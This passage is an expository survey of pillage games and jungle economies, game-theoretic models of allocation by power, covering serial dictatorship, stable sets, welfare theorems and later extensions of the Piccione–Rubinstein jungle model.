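# Pillage games and jungle economies as formal models of allocation by power

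## What does it mean for power to decide who holds what?

Jungle economies and pillage games are mathematical models of societies in which the strong can take what the weak hold, and no court or police force protects property. An agent (a person, firm, tribe or state) keeps whatever no stronger agent both wants and can seize. The models are used to find which divisions of the goods would last. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) introduced the jungle economy, in which agents have a fixed order of strength. *Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) introduced the pillage game, in which agents can act in groups and wealth makes a group stronger. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) published a related model of which group of powerful agents can hold together once it has pushed out everyone else.

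"Power" here includes more than violence. Piccione and Rubinstein mention seniority, which decides who gets the good spaces in an office car park, and the ability to persuade people to act against their own interest. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, add junior employees who put up with abusive bosses and merchant ships that surrender to pirates. In cases like these, the weaker side gives way because both sides already know how a fight would end. Rowat and Kerber suspect that the words "pillage" and "jungle" are misleading, because they suggest rare clashes between strangers, while the models fit settled relationships better.

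### From owning to taking

In an exchange economy, the standard market model, agents start with goods they own and trade voluntarily. The theorist specifies each agent's preferences and initial holdings (the agent's endowment). These are the model's primitives, which the theorist takes as given and uses to derive the rest, including prices and who ends up with what.

Suppose Ada owns ten fish and Ben owns ten loaves, and both would like some of each. Because Ben owns his loaves, he can turn down any offer. So however the bargaining goes, he ends up with a bundle he likes at least as well as ten loaves.

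Now strike out the list of endowments and write a ranking of strength in its place, with Ada above Ben. Preferences stay as they were, and so does the total stock of food. Ada takes the fish and loaves she wants, and Ben gets the rest. It makes no difference that Ben had the loaves this morning; if Ada had started with nothing at all, the outcome would be the same. Ben's floor has gone, and his dinner now depends on how much Ada can eat. (Piccione and Rubinstein put a limit on what each agent can use. Otherwise the strongest agent would simply take everything.)

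As Piccione and Rubinstein define the two models, the only formal difference is that the jungle has a ranking of agents by strength in place of the market's initial endowments. They acknowledge that they do not explain where strength comes from, and they point out that the market model also leaves the origin of endowments unexplained.

The market involves power, as the jungle does. Ben could keep his loaves in the market only because something stopped Ada from grabbing them. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, observe that economists rarely state their assumption that somebody enforces property rights perfectly and at no cost. An endowment is therefore also a kind of power, the power to keep, and economists who build market models assume that every owner has it without having to secure it.

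In closing remarks that he signed separately from his co-author, Rubinstein concluded from this parallel that whether one approves of the market or the jungle depends on what the agents bring into it. If their initial wealth came from dishonesty or accident, the market's result is flawed too. The jungle might look tolerable if power reflected something a society values, but not if it reflected brute force.

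### Dominance, the core and the stable set

An allocation lists how much of each good every agent holds. For example, with three agents and one unit of a single good, the allocation (½, ½, 0) gives half to each of the first two agents and nothing to the third.

An allocation is Pareto efficient when nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. This is a weak test of a society, since (1, 0, 0), where one agent holds everything, is efficient. When there is a single good and everybody wants more of it, every allocation that hands out the whole unit is efficient. Efficiency therefore rules out no allocation in Jordan's basic setting, where agents divide a fixed amount of one kind of wealth. It can rule some out in the jungle economy, where there are many goods and people might hold ones they would all gain from swapping.

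A coalition is any group of agents acting together, or a single agent. One allocation dominates another if the coalition of agents who would gain from switching to it is more powerful than the coalition of those who would lose. Agents whose holdings would stay the same take no part. Power is measured before the change, which matters when wealth adds to power, because a coalition can't use the wealth it would gain to help it win.

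The core is the set of allocations that no other allocation dominates. Aumann's *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (1961) credits Gillies with the first explicit definition and treats core outcomes as a game's equilibrium states, which the players are under no pressure to leave.

In a small example, Ada, Ben and Cleo divide one unit by majority. Two agents always beat one, and when one agent faces one other, the richer wins. Rowat and Kerber call this the majority pillage game. Under any allocation, somebody holds a positive amount, and the other two can take it and share it, so both gain. Every allocation is therefore dominated, and the core is empty. The core is also empty without the tie-breaking rule for one-on-one contests. Dán (2025), in the university lecture course *Computational Game Theory*, lists the plain three-player majority game as a case with an empty core.

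In the book that founded game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed a less strict test of which allocations can last, called the stable set. No allocation in a stable set dominates another in the set (internal stability), and every allocation outside the set is dominated by one inside it (external stability).

In the majority example the stable set consists of (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½). Both halves of the definition are easy to check:

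- Internal stability: to move from the first allocation to the second, Cleo must gain half and Ben must lose half, while Ada's share stays put. That is one against one, and Ben is the richer, so he keeps what he has. The other moves inside the set fail in the same way.
- External stability: at any allocation outside the set, at least two agents hold less than half each. Those two would rather split the whole unit between themselves, and they outnumber the third.

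An allocation in the stable set can still be open to a profitable raid. At (½, ½, 0), Cleo can suggest to Ada that they rob Ben and settle on (0.6, 0, 0.4). Both would gain, so the raid would succeed. But the new allocation lies outside the set, and Ben and Cleo can then rob Ada and move to (0, ½, ½). Ada, who started with half, would end with nothing, so she turns Cleo down if she foresees this. An allocation in the core doesn't depend on such foresight, because no profitable raid is possible.

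The stable set doesn't determine which pair shares the unit and who goes without. It may also not exist. Rowat and Kerber show how easily existence can fail in the abstract with a cycle of three outcomes, where *x* dominates *y*, *y* dominates *z* and *z* dominates *x*. Any two of these include one that dominates the other, and any one alone fails to dominate one of the others, so no collection of them meets both conditions.

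### From Hobbes to the jungle

In 1651, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued for the state by describing life without one, which he called the "state of nature". Jung (2008), in *Spatial Pillage Game*, gives an economist's version. Without a government, nobody's wealth is secure. People can band together to protect what they have, but some members are then tempted to rob the others, so it is doubtful whether any distribution of wealth is stable.

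Economists recognized early that people can gain goods by taking them from others, but they mostly left the subject alone. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth divided self-interested action into "contract", which has the consent of those it affects, and "war", which doesn't. Vilfredo Pareto wrote in 1906 that people put their efforts either into producing goods or into appropriating the goods of others. Skaperdas and Vaidya quote both men and complain that economics went on to develop only the study of production and contract. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) name Trygve Haavelmo as the first economist, to their knowledge, to model the choice between producing and appropriating. They could find no discernible impact from his 1954 model, although his work in econometrics was very influential.

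The topic returned in the 1970s through political theory. Houba and Luttens (2025), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, trace its development from Winston Bush, who described anarchy as universal predation, to Gordon Tullock, who argued that a government able to enforce the law gives people a reason to produce again. James Buchanan then turned to the constitutional rules that constrain those who govern. These writers treated anarchy mainly as a problem to be solved by institutions.

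The economics of conflict took shape from the late 1980s. Dan Usher studied how despotism and anarchy evolve. Stergios Skaperdas analysed the trade-off between productive and coercive work when nobody has property rights, and Herschel Grossman modelled agents who divide their effort between production and taking things outside the law. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, defined anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. He argued that it is a fragile order that lasts only if, among other conditions, extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns.

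In all this work, fighting uses up resources, since a day spent making spears can't be spent growing food. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe the standard device, a contest in which each side spends resources on arms to raise its probability of winning. That probability depends on how much both sides spend, and the weaker side usually has some chance.

The models of 2006 to 2008 leave out production, arming and luck. In Jordan's game, any coalition can pillage any less powerful one "costlessly and with certainty", and pillage destroys nothing. The remaining question is which distribution lasts.

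### The three models side by side

| | Jungle economy | Pillage game | Ruling-coalition model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by | Piccione and Rubinstein | Jordan | Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin |
| Where power comes from | A fixed ranking of agents by strength | A power function: a rule that gives each coalition's power from its members and their wealth | A fixed amount of power for each agent, added up across a coalition |
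| Do coalitions form? | Not in the basic model | Yes, any group can act | Yes, and a strong enough group can expel the rest |
| Does wealth add to power? | No | Yes | No |
| What counts as stable | A jungle equilibrium: no agent both wants and is able to take more from a weaker agent or from unclaimed goods | An allocation in the core, or a stable set of allocations | A self-enforcing coalition: no smaller group is both strong enough to expel the rest and itself safe from a further split |

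The row on coalitions needs a small caveat because secondary accounts differ. Jung writes that the jungle model allows coalitions, but Piccione and Rubinstein exclude them from the basic model because the usual treatment of an exchange economy also leaves them out. They plan to treat coalitions more fully in future work.

The deepest difference between the two models is how they treat wealth. In a jungle economy, a strong agent who loses everything is still strong and can take it all back. In a pillage game, a transfer of goods also shifts the balance of power, so a gift can endanger the giver. Jordan's *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* gives the example of land reform. Redistributing land might raise a country's total output by enough to compensate the old landowners. But by giving up the land, they may also lose the power to make anyone pay them, so they block the reform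 and the extra output is never produced. Rowat and Kerber explain that older cooperative game theory had trouble even stating this problem, because its standard forms make a coalition's power depend on who its members are and not on what they hold.

### Why taking is free in these models

Free and certain taking is obviously false as a description of most robbery. Theorists have several reasons for assuming it anyway.

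Piccione and Rubinstein left the costs of coercion out of the jungle to make a fair comparison with the textbook exchange economy, which has no transaction or policing costs. Treating the two models alike also served a purpose that was satirical, or close to it. When Rubinstein lectures on the paper, he asks the audience to imagine the first class of an economics course at the "University of the Jungle", so that they hear how the familiar theorems sound when the starting point is force.

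Rowat and Kerber give more technical reasons for not modelling the fight itself. If a contest uses up resources, the outcome can't be efficient, so the analyst has settled the question of efficiency by assumption. A model of a fight also needs rules about who moves when and what each side may do. Where no institutions exist, the players would presumably fight over those rules too. Working directly with dominance avoids having to choose the rules.

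Rubinstein also argues in the same closing remarks that if everyone knows who is stronger, the weaker agent hands over the goods without resisting and no one wastes anything. He adds that societies often develop rituals that help people recognise relative power, so they don't waste resources finding out.

This last argument holds for fighting, but it leaves out arming. Garfinkel and Skaperdas stress that adversaries who never fight may still arm, because weapons deter attack and improve the terms of a settlement. Surrender therefore wastes little when strength is fixed, like height or seniority, but may waste a great deal when agents can buy strength. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that the exchange economy likewise ignores the incentive to produce goods. That seems right as a defence of the comparison, but it doesn't make the omission small. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that the losses from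 conflict far exceed the usual estimates of losses from the distortions of taxes and trade barriers.

The costless models therefore can't be used to predict how much a society would spend on arms or how often the weaker side would win. They also treat the absence of law as permanent. In *The Emergence of Enforcement*, Anderlini, Felli and Piccione (2024) ask how mechanisms that enforce cooperation could emerge in a society that starts with none and whose agents have only raw power. Piccione is one of the two inventors of the jungle model.

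## Who gets what in the jungle economy?

The jungle of Piccione and Rubinstein contains several kinds of goods, with a fixed total of each. Every agent has preferences over bundles, which are lists of how much of each good an agent has. Agents always prefer more of any good, and a tiny change in a bundle never causes a jump in how much an agent likes it.

Each agent also has a consumption set, which contains every bundle the agent can use. The outer edge of this set is the consumption bound. An agent who can use two bundles can also use any mixture of them, and an agent who can use a bundle can also use any smaller one.

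The agents are ranked by strength, with no ties or cycles, and everybody knows the ranking. Agent 1 is the strongest, agent 2 comes next, and so on down to agent N.

An allocation gives a bundle zᵢ to each agent i and leaves a bundle z₀ unclaimed. It is a jungle equilibrium if no agent i can find a usable bundle y that i likes better than zᵢ and that satisfies either

y ≤ zᵢ + z₀, or y ≤ zᵢ + zⱼ for some weaker agent j.

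The inequalities apply to each good separately. So an agent may add to its own goods either the unclaimed goods or the goods of one weaker agent, and throw away whatever doesn't fit.

### The strongest agent chooses first

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a jungle equilibrium always exists by constructing one:

1. Agent 1 takes its best usable bundle from the whole stock.
2. Agent 2 takes its best usable bundle from what remains.
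3. The others follow in order of strength, and anything left after agent N has chosen stays unclaimed.

If w is the total stock, agent i chooses its best usable bundle y subject to y ≤ w − (z₁ + … + zᵢ₋₁). Economists call this procedure serial dictatorship. The result is stable because everything that weaker agents hold, and everything unclaimed, was available when agent i chose, so i would already have taken any of it that it wanted.

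In the paper's simplest example, there are as many houses as agents, each agent can use only one, and nobody is indifferent between two houses. Rubinstein (2012), in *The Jungle Tale and the Market Tale*, tells a version with six warriors, A to F in order of strength, and six homesteads. A and B both want the vineyard most. A gets it, and B falls back on the beach, which was the first choice of both D and E. C takes the oil field, his first choice. D settles for a forest and E for the tomb of a king. F, the weakest, gets the last homestead, which has the nightclub and was his first choice.

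There are 720 ways to assign six homesteads to six warriors, and exactly one of them is a jungle equilibrium. Suppose there were two, and consider the strongest warrior who gets different homesteads in them. Every stronger warrior holds the same homestead in both. So in the equilibrium this warrior likes less, a weaker warrior holds the homestead he prefers, and he would seize it.

Rubinstein warns that the procedure is a tool for the proof and doesn't describe how a jungle would behave, since nobody there calls out names in order. But Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in *No Prices No Games!*, show that a disorderly scramble for houses leads to the same allocation. Everybody starts homeless. In each round, every homeless agent goes to the best house that is either empty or held by someone weaker, and the strongest claimant to each house moves in. The strongest homeless agent in any round always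 wins a house, and nobody can later evict that agent. The scramble therefore ends within as many rounds as there are agents.

When goods are divisible, the consumption bound decides how much gets past the strongest agent. In the paper's numerical example, there are two agents and three goods, with a total stock of (1, 5/2, 2). Call the stronger agent Ada and the weaker one Ben. Each can use at most 3 units in all, and they have the same tastes, with utility

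3x₁ + 2√(3 + x₂) + 2√(3 + x₃).

A unit of good 1 is always worth 3 to Ada and Ben, while a unit of either other good adds less than 0.6. So Ada starts by taking the only unit of good 1. She has room for two more units, and she takes one each of goods 2 and 3 because each adds less the more she has of it. This gives her the bundle (1, 1, 1). Ben gets (0, 3/2, 1), which totals 2.5 units and is within his limit. Ada's utility is 11 and Ben's is about 8.2. If Ben were stronger, he would get Ada's bundle and she would get his.

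### Why one victim at a time is enough

In the equilibrium test, an agent can rob only one weaker agent at a time. The test looks too lenient, because an allocation might pass even though robbing two agents at once would upset it.

Suppose Ada, the strongest agent, has a cart full of potatoes, while Ben has a pile of bolts and Cleo has the matching nuts. Ada values either the bolts or the nuts alone slightly less than the potatoes she would have to throw out to make room for them, but she would gladly fill the cart with both. No raid on a single victim helps her, so the allocation passes the test even though she could do much better by raiding both.

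Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such cases by assuming a "smooth" jungle. In a smooth jungle, utility rises with every good, agents strictly prefer a mixture to either of two bundles they like equally, and neither utility nor the edge of any consumption set has kinks. Ada's taste for nuts and bolts isn't smooth, because an extra bolt suddenly loses most of its value when the nuts run out.

They then show that in a smooth jungle, an agent who could gain by robbing several victims could also gain by robbing one. They compare goods by the utility each adds per unit of room it takes up. Suppose a raid on several victims would raise an agent's utility without overfilling the cart. Then at least one good the agent gains must add more utility per unit of room than at least one good the agent drops. So the agent could also gain by swapping a little of the worse good for a little of the better one.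 A small enough amount of a single good can always come from one weaker agent or from the unclaimed pile.

A smooth jungle therefore has only one equilibrium, the allocation that serial dictatorship produces. Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017) found in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* that other allocations can also be equilibria under slightly weaker assumptions.

### The two welfare theorems

Two standard results in economics favour competitive markets. Under the first welfare theorem, a competitive market's outcome is Pareto efficient. Under the second, given suitable assumptions, a market can reach any efficient allocation if the agents start with the right endowments. Piccione and Rubinstein ask whether each theorem has a counterpart in the jungle.

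The first does. Suppose somebody proposes a change to the allocation that serial dictatorship produces, and the change makes nobody worse off. Ada, at the top, already has the one bundle she likes best of all those available, so any change to it would hurt her, and she must keep it. Ben then has the best bundle he can make from the rest, so he must keep his too. The same reasoning applies to everyone below them, so no part of the allocation can change.

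As in the second welfare theorem, every efficient assignment of houses is a jungle equilibrium under some power ranking. In any efficient assignment, at least one agent has their favourite house, because otherwise some agents could pass their houses round in a circle and all be better off. To build the ranking, we put such an agent at the top, set agent and house aside, and repeat with those who remain.

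With divisible goods, some efficient allocations don't arise from any ranking, because a finite number of agents has a finite number of rankings, while there are infinitely many efficient allocations. Ada and Ben can be ranked in only two ways, so their jungle has only two possible outcomes. An even split would give each of them (1/2, 5/4, 1) and a utility of about 9.6. This split is also efficient, but neither ranking produces it.

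In a market, a planner who dislikes the distribution can transfer a little wealth from one person to another and let them trade to a new allocation. The jungle model only ranks people by strength, so a planner there can change their order but can't make anyone slightly stronger. In closing remarks he signed alone, Piccione observes that to the extent the jungle rules out redistributing power, it also rules out redistributing goods.

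### Are the strong also rich?

In some markets, money has the same effect as strength. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a chief who owns all the houses and cares only about gold, and merchants who own gold and care only about houses. If every merchant has a different amount of gold, the richest gets the house they like best, the next richest gets their favorite of the rest, and so on. If force decides instead, and the chief is the weakest and richer merchants are stronger, each merchant gets the same house as in the market.

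Nothing in a jungle has a price, so it is harder to tell who is rich. The authors treat each agent's equilibrium bundle as private property, open an imaginary market and look for prices at which nobody would want to trade. These prices give the value of each bundle.

With houses, such prices always exist, and one can always set them so that stronger agents hold more expensive houses. But if everyone else ranks the strongest agent's favourite house last, there are also such prices at which the strongest agent is the poorest.

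Richter and Rubinstein give an example in which the strongest agent must be in the cheaper of two clubs. Each club has two places, and the four agents are numbered from strongest to weakest. Agent 1 prefers club *a* and the other three prefer club *b*. Agents 2 and 3 fill club *b*, so agent 4 has to join club *a*. Agent 4 would move if *b* were no more expensive, so *b* must be more expensive, and agent 1 is in the cheaper club even though it is the strongest and has its preferred choice.

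Strength and wealth go together when all agents have the same tastes and consumption sets, provided suitable prices exist. A weaker agent likes a stronger agent's bundle at least as much as their own, so they would buy it if it were cheaper.

Ada and Ben have the same tastes and limits, but no prices would lead both of them to choose the goods they hold. Ada holds equal amounts of goods 2 and 3, which she values alike, so the two goods would have to cost the same. At equal prices, Ben would also want equal amounts, but he has 3/2 of one and 1 of the other.

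Piccione and Rubinstein therefore use a sequence of price lists. They set the price of good 1 at 1, keep the price of good 2 at about 0.94 times that of good 3, and let both shrink towards zero. As these prices shrink, what Ada and Ben would want to buy gets closer to what they already have. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every smooth jungle has a sequence like this. In the limit, the goods that a stronger agent uses up become infinitely more expensive than those a weaker agent uses up, which makes the stronger agent infinitely richer.

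I wouldn't make much of "infinitely" as a description of inequality. Nobody in the jungle trades at these prices, and Ben's utility is still 8.2 against Ada's 11.

Becoming stronger may or may not make an agent in the housing jungle rich, but it never makes the agent worse off. Richter and Rubinstein explain that the agents who are still stronger choose as before, and the agent who gained strength now chooses earlier.

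Who gets what depends on the details of the model. Piccione and Rubinstein (2004), in *The curse of wealth and power*, studied a related game with a single good, wealth, of which everybody wants as much as possible. All agents decide at the same time whether to rob one weaker agent, at a small cost. A robber gets everything the victim has, including whatever the victim has just stolen. Suppose three agents, in order of strength, start with 5, 3 and 2. The strongest robs the second. The second has no reason to rob the third, because the strongest would take the loot. The second ends with nothing, while the third keeps 2. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that with three or more agents, if the stronger start out richer and the cost of robbery is small enough, the second strongest always expects to end up worse off than somebody weaker.

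In the jungle economy, the second agent is safer because the strongest agent eventually has enough.

### How much depends on the consumption bound

Without the bound, Ada would take the entire stock in the first step, and serial dictatorship would end there. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that this equilibrium would be uninteresting, and they expect some readers to object that they have assumed the problem away.

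They answer that a person can physically consume only so much, so a model with bounds is no less realistic than one without them. They agree that a bounded desire for wealth is implausible. But they argue that people want great wealth for influence, display or status, and that economists shouldn't model these desires the same way as the desire to satisfy basic needs. Standard market models also leave these desires out.

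They also mention an interpretation in which the bound is the most an agent can protect. This would fit a lawless society well and let people want more than they hold. But the authors warn that it would undermine their efficiency result, because goods that somebody would enjoy might lie unclaimed if nobody could guard them.

Their defence is convincing for bread but much less so for land. A person can only eat so much, but a landowner can always use another field, if only to rent it out. The assumption also matters far more in the jungle than in the market, where Ben can refuse to sell, however much Ada wants.

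Richter and Rubinstein have an example that shows how sensitive the result is. Agents share a pie of size 1, and each has an ideal amount beyond which more pie is unwelcome. Suppose there are five of them:

| Ideal amount for each agent | What the five get, strongest first | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0 |
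| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Every row has the same power ranking and the same total to divide. The weakest agent gets as much as anyone else when appetites are small, and nothing when they are large.

### Why the authors built a jungle

In separate comments at the end of their paper, Piccione and Rubinstein describe rather different aims for it. Piccione presents it as theory. He wanted to show how much there is to analyse when agents allocate goods by force, and he admits that production fits awkwardly into the model.

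Rubinstein calls the paper a rhetorical exercise, meant to shed light on the implicit message that economics students receive from their teachers. He gives a jungle version of each usual argument for markets. The jungle encourages people to become strong, just as markets encourage them to produce, and a society needs strong people to defend itself. The jungle also makes use of the natural willingness to dominate, as markets do of the natural desire for wealth, and it needs no central government. He answers the objection that labour is different from other goods by pointing to the long history of slavery. He adds that he is not arguing for the jungle.

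In *The Jungle Tale and the Market Tale*, Rubinstein adds a lecture on the market to his imaginary lecture at the University of the Jungle. The jungle professor, whose students have passed an entrance test in marksmanship and push-ups, promises to show how "an iron hand – not an invisible one" leads to efficiency without government intervention. He later says with pride that "the weaker ones receive only the stronger ones' leftovers". Both lecturers define an equilibrium, prove that it exists and is efficient, and finish by admiring their own system. Rubinstein writes that his main aim was to criticise how universities teach economics, and that he also wanted to show how easily a teacher can impress students with an elegant model.

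*Equilibrium in a Civilized Jungle* (Rubinstein and Yıldız, 2021) confirms that the jungle model was at least partly a critique of economists who use the welfare theorems to praise the market. Osborne and Rubinstein (2020) present the house version of the model in a textbook chapter, *A jungle*.

The satire works against anyone who defends markets by citing only the efficiency theorem, because the same defence applies to the jungle, but it doesn't show that the two systems are equally good. In *The Market and the Jungle*, Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli (2026) identify one difference that appears once people can pay each other. Suppose Ada values a lake house at 10 and a hill house at 9, while Ben values them at 20 and 1. In the jungle, Ada takes the lake house, and the total value is 11. In a market, even if Ada owned the lake house, Ben could pay her 5 to swap. Both would gain, and the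 total would rise to 29. Their jungle has no institution to enforce such a payment, so the swap doesn't happen, and the outcome is Pareto efficient only if money can't change hands. They prove that when people's occupations are the same in both systems, the market achieves the largest possible total value.

### Efficiency and the weakest agent

The market's larger total can still be divided very unequally, as both of Rubinstein's lecturers concede with the same example. A person with asthma would be better off living far from the sea, but may be too weak to get the inland homestead in the jungle, and in the market it may belong to someone who happened to inherit it. Either outcome can be efficient, because moving the person with asthma inland would make the present occupant worse off.

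Ada and Ben's jungle allocation and their even split are both efficient too, although Ben does better under the even split. The allocations in the last two rows of the pie table are efficient as well, even though the weakest agent gets nothing. In the proof that the jungle is efficient, the weakest agent chooses last from whatever the others have left, and the proof still holds if they have left nothing.

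## Which jungle results survive weaker assumptions?

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that a smooth jungle has exactly one equilibrium, which is efficient. Other economists have since loosened most of the assumptions behind this result, and efficiency often fails when they do. The weakest agent usually stays badly off, though a few of the changes help it.

### Taking from several agents at once

The equilibrium test lets an agent rob only one weaker agent at a time. This restriction makes no difference in a smooth jungle, but Houba and colleagues allow tastes that aren't smooth. In one example, Ada and Ben share a jungle containing one unit of each of three goods. Both can use the goods only in equal amounts, so a surplus of any one good is worth nothing to them. Serial dictatorship would give Ada everything.

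But suppose Ada holds good 1, Ben holds good 2 and good 3 is unclaimed. As with the nuts and bolts, neither of the missing goods helps Ada without the other, so the allocation passes the test even though Ada and Ben both have zero utility. There are infinitely many equilibria like this one, because Ada could also hold some of goods 2 and 3. Ben gains from none of them, because any good 2 he holds is useless without the other goods.

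These extra equilibria disappear if Ada can take from Ben and from the unclaimed pile at once. Houba and colleagues prove that when agents can take from any number of weaker agents at once, the equilibria are exactly the allocations that serial dictatorship can produce. The proof doesn't assume that preferences are smooth, or even that agents want more of every good.

In an example from Richter and Rubinstein, letting the strong rob more people at once helps everyone. There are three agents and one unit of each of three goods. Each agent can use at most one unit in total and has utility x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃. If each agent holds all of a different good, everyone's utility is 1. The strongest agent can't gain by robbing one other agent, since the last term stays at zero until she has some of all three goods. If she can rob both, she takes a third of each good, which brings her to the one-unit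 limit. The others then do the same, and everyone's utility rises to about 1.04.

### Goods the strongest agent doesn't need

Even when the outcome is still that of a serial dictatorship, it may not be efficient. The proof of efficiency relies on each agent having a single best bundle. If Ada has several equally good best bundles, she could choose one that leaves Ben much worse off than another would.

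Suppose there are two bags of flour and one bag of sugar. Ada uses flour and sugar only in equal amounts, so she needs one bag of each. Ben can use either. Ada might leave the second bag of flour for Ben or keep it, and both outcomes are equilibria because Ben can't take anything from her. In Houba and colleagues' version of this example, Ben's utility is 1 if Ada leaves him the spare good and 0 if she keeps it. The second outcome is inefficient, and only a gift from Ada can correct that.

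In another example from Houba and colleagues, there is one unit each of two goods, and Ada can use one unit in total. She doesn't care which good it is, while Ben likes a mixture. If Ada takes all of one good, Ben's utility is 1. If she takes half of each, it is about 1.41. If she starts with an inefficient mix, she and Ben would have to trade to reach an efficient outcome, and Houba and colleagues leave open whether she has any reason to trade. They acknowledge that such cases are rare. If Ada liked one good even slightly better, she would take that one, and the outcome would be efficient again. The spare flour example is harder to dismiss, since people often hold things they don't use.

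A jungle may have no equilibrium if strong agents care about what the others have. Richter and Rubinstein put three agents in three houses on a circle, where a stronger agent can force a weaker one to swap houses. The strongest agent wants to live just clockwise of the second strongest, who wants to live just clockwise of the strongest. In any arrangement, one of these two has their wish, and the weakest agent lives in the house the other wants. That agent then forces the weakest to swap, so there is no equilibrium.

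### Production

The basic jungle has a fixed stock of goods. Piccione and Rubinstein briefly extend the model to production by replacing that stock with a set of bundles that the economy can produce, and each agent has a claim on the output. An agent can upset an allocation only by proposing a production plan that gives them a better bundle, reduces the claim of at most one weaker agent, and leaves everyone else with the same goods as before.

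Serial dictatorship still applies in a jungle with production, but each agent chooses a bundle that the economy can produce together with the bundles of stronger agents. In a smooth jungle, the outcome is again the only equilibrium, and it is efficient.

The result also requires that whenever the economy can make more of one good, it can do so by making less of any single other good. This is true if, for example, everything takes some labour and more labour always yields more output. It fails if planks need only wood, nails need only iron and carts need both. To get another cart, Ada would have to cut the output of both planks and nails. If Ben has the claim to the planks and Cleo to the nails, Ada would again have to take from two people.

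A new plan may also reassign a stronger agent's labour, as long as that agent's consumption stays the same. Ben could therefore send Ada to a different job, even though he is weaker. Piccione and Rubinstein concede that such reassignment can be problematic.

At the end of the paper, Piccione warns that the efficiency result depends on who chooses the production methods. Suppose Ada wants a warm house and can burn either logs or peat. Ben needs logs to build with and has no use for peat. If Ada burns the logs, Ben loses his building material and Ada is no warmer than she would be with peat. An efficient equilibrium exists, but the jungle may not reach it if Ada ignores how Ben fares. Piccione suspects that this kind of waste is more common with production than without it. He also points out that it isn't clear how firms would work where nobody owns anything.

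Production doesn't improve the weakest agent's position. His work may add to what the economy can make, but the set of possible bundles is the same however little he gets, so he can't bargain by threatening to work less.

### Trade after taking

In Houba and Luttens's model, a stronger agent can take from a weaker one before the two bargain over trades. Within a contested set of allocations, she can change who holds what as she pleases, but property rights protect every allocation outside it. If the bargaining fails, both agents keep what they hold after the taking, so her taking works as a threat in the bargaining.

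In their numerical example, there are four units each of two goods, and Ben starts with all of them. Ada's utility is the amount she has of good 1 times the amount she has of good 2. Ben's is the sum of the square roots of his amounts. Ada can seize any available bundle that satisfies

4z₁ + 3z₂ ≤ 16,

where z₁ and z₂ are her amounts of the two goods. What she seizes depends on who will have the upper hand in the bargaining:

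| Who dictates the terms of trade | Ada first takes | Ben has left | Ben has after trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | (2, 8/3) | (2, 4/3) | about (1.69, 1.69) |
| Ada | (1, 4) | (3, 0) | (0.75, 0.75) |

If Ben will dictate the terms of the trade, Ada can't expect to gain from it, so she takes the bundle she likes best, as she would in a jungle without trade.

If Ada will dictate the terms of trade, she takes the bundle that hurts Ben most. This gives her a utility of 4 at first, when she could have had about 5.3. But Ben is left with none of good 2 and wants some badly enough to give up most of his good 1 for a little. After the trade, Ada has 3.25 units of each good and a utility of about 10.6.

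Houba and Luttens prove that credible threats, those a far-sighted Ada would use, always lie on the outer edge of what she can seize, between the bundle she likes best and the one that is worst for Ben. As her bargaining power grows, her threat moves from her favorite bundle to the one worst for Ben. They conclude that the ordinary jungle outcome is rarely the right starting point for trade.

Trade may therefore leave the weaker agent worse off than robbery alone would. Without trade, Ben would keep (2, 4/3), which he likes about as much as 1.65 units of each good. When trade is possible, he ends up with the equivalent of 0.75 units of each at worst and 1.69 at best. He could do even worse with different tastes. For example, if he could use the goods only in equal amounts, three units of good 1 alone would be worthless to him, and Ada could bargain him down to nothing.

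The limit on what Ada can seize protects Ben. If every allocation were contested, she would take everything and leave nothing to trade. To explain the limit, Houba and Luttens add a version in which taking requires effort and may fail. Ada chooses how hard to try, and more effort raises her chance of success. Ben keeps what he has if she fails, and he can never take anything from her. She won't try to seize goods that aren't worth the effort, so Ben keeps those.

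### When strength is tied, local or random

Serial dictatorship needs a strict ranking of the agents. *Pareto-minimality in the jungle* (Crettez, 2020) lets some agents in the housing jungle be equally strong. An equilibrium still exists, but there may be several, and some may be inefficient.

If equals can't evict each other, an equilibrium can be inefficient. Suppose Ada and Ben are equally strong, Ada prefers the lake house and Ben prefers the hill house. If each is living in the other's favourite, neither can force a move, even though both would gain from swapping. If both prefer the lake house, whoever is already there can stay. In the original jungle, initial ownership made no difference.

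Crettez also shows that jungle equilibria need not be Pareto-minimal. An allocation is Pareto-minimal if nobody can become worse off without somebody else becoming better off. An allocation can be both Pareto-minimal and efficient. If Ada is again the stronger and both she and Ben want the lake house, Ada gets it, and a swap would hurt her and help him, so the outcome has both properties. But if Ada wants the lake house and Ben wants the hill house, Ben gets his first choice too, because Ada doesn't want it. A swap would then hurt them both, so this equilibrium is not Pareto-minimal.

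Strength may also vary from place to place. Richter and Rubinstein consider a separate power ranking for each house, so Ada could evict Ben from the lake house but perhaps not from the hill house. An equilibrium always exists because the problem has the same form as matching students with colleges when each side has preferences over the other. There may be more than one equilibrium, and at least one is weakly efficient, meaning that no other assignment would make every agent strictly better off.

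An agent who is the strongest contender for a house ends up with that house or one he likes at least as much. If Ben is the strongest contender for the hill house and is left with somewhere he likes less, he will take the hill house. This guarantee holds even if he ranks last for every other house.

Chance can also replace a fixed ranking. In *From Jungle to Civilized Economy* (Schwarz 2019), agents claim part of a stock of goods and can fight duels over it. Fighting takes effort, and because all agents fight equally well, each has an even chance of winning a duel.

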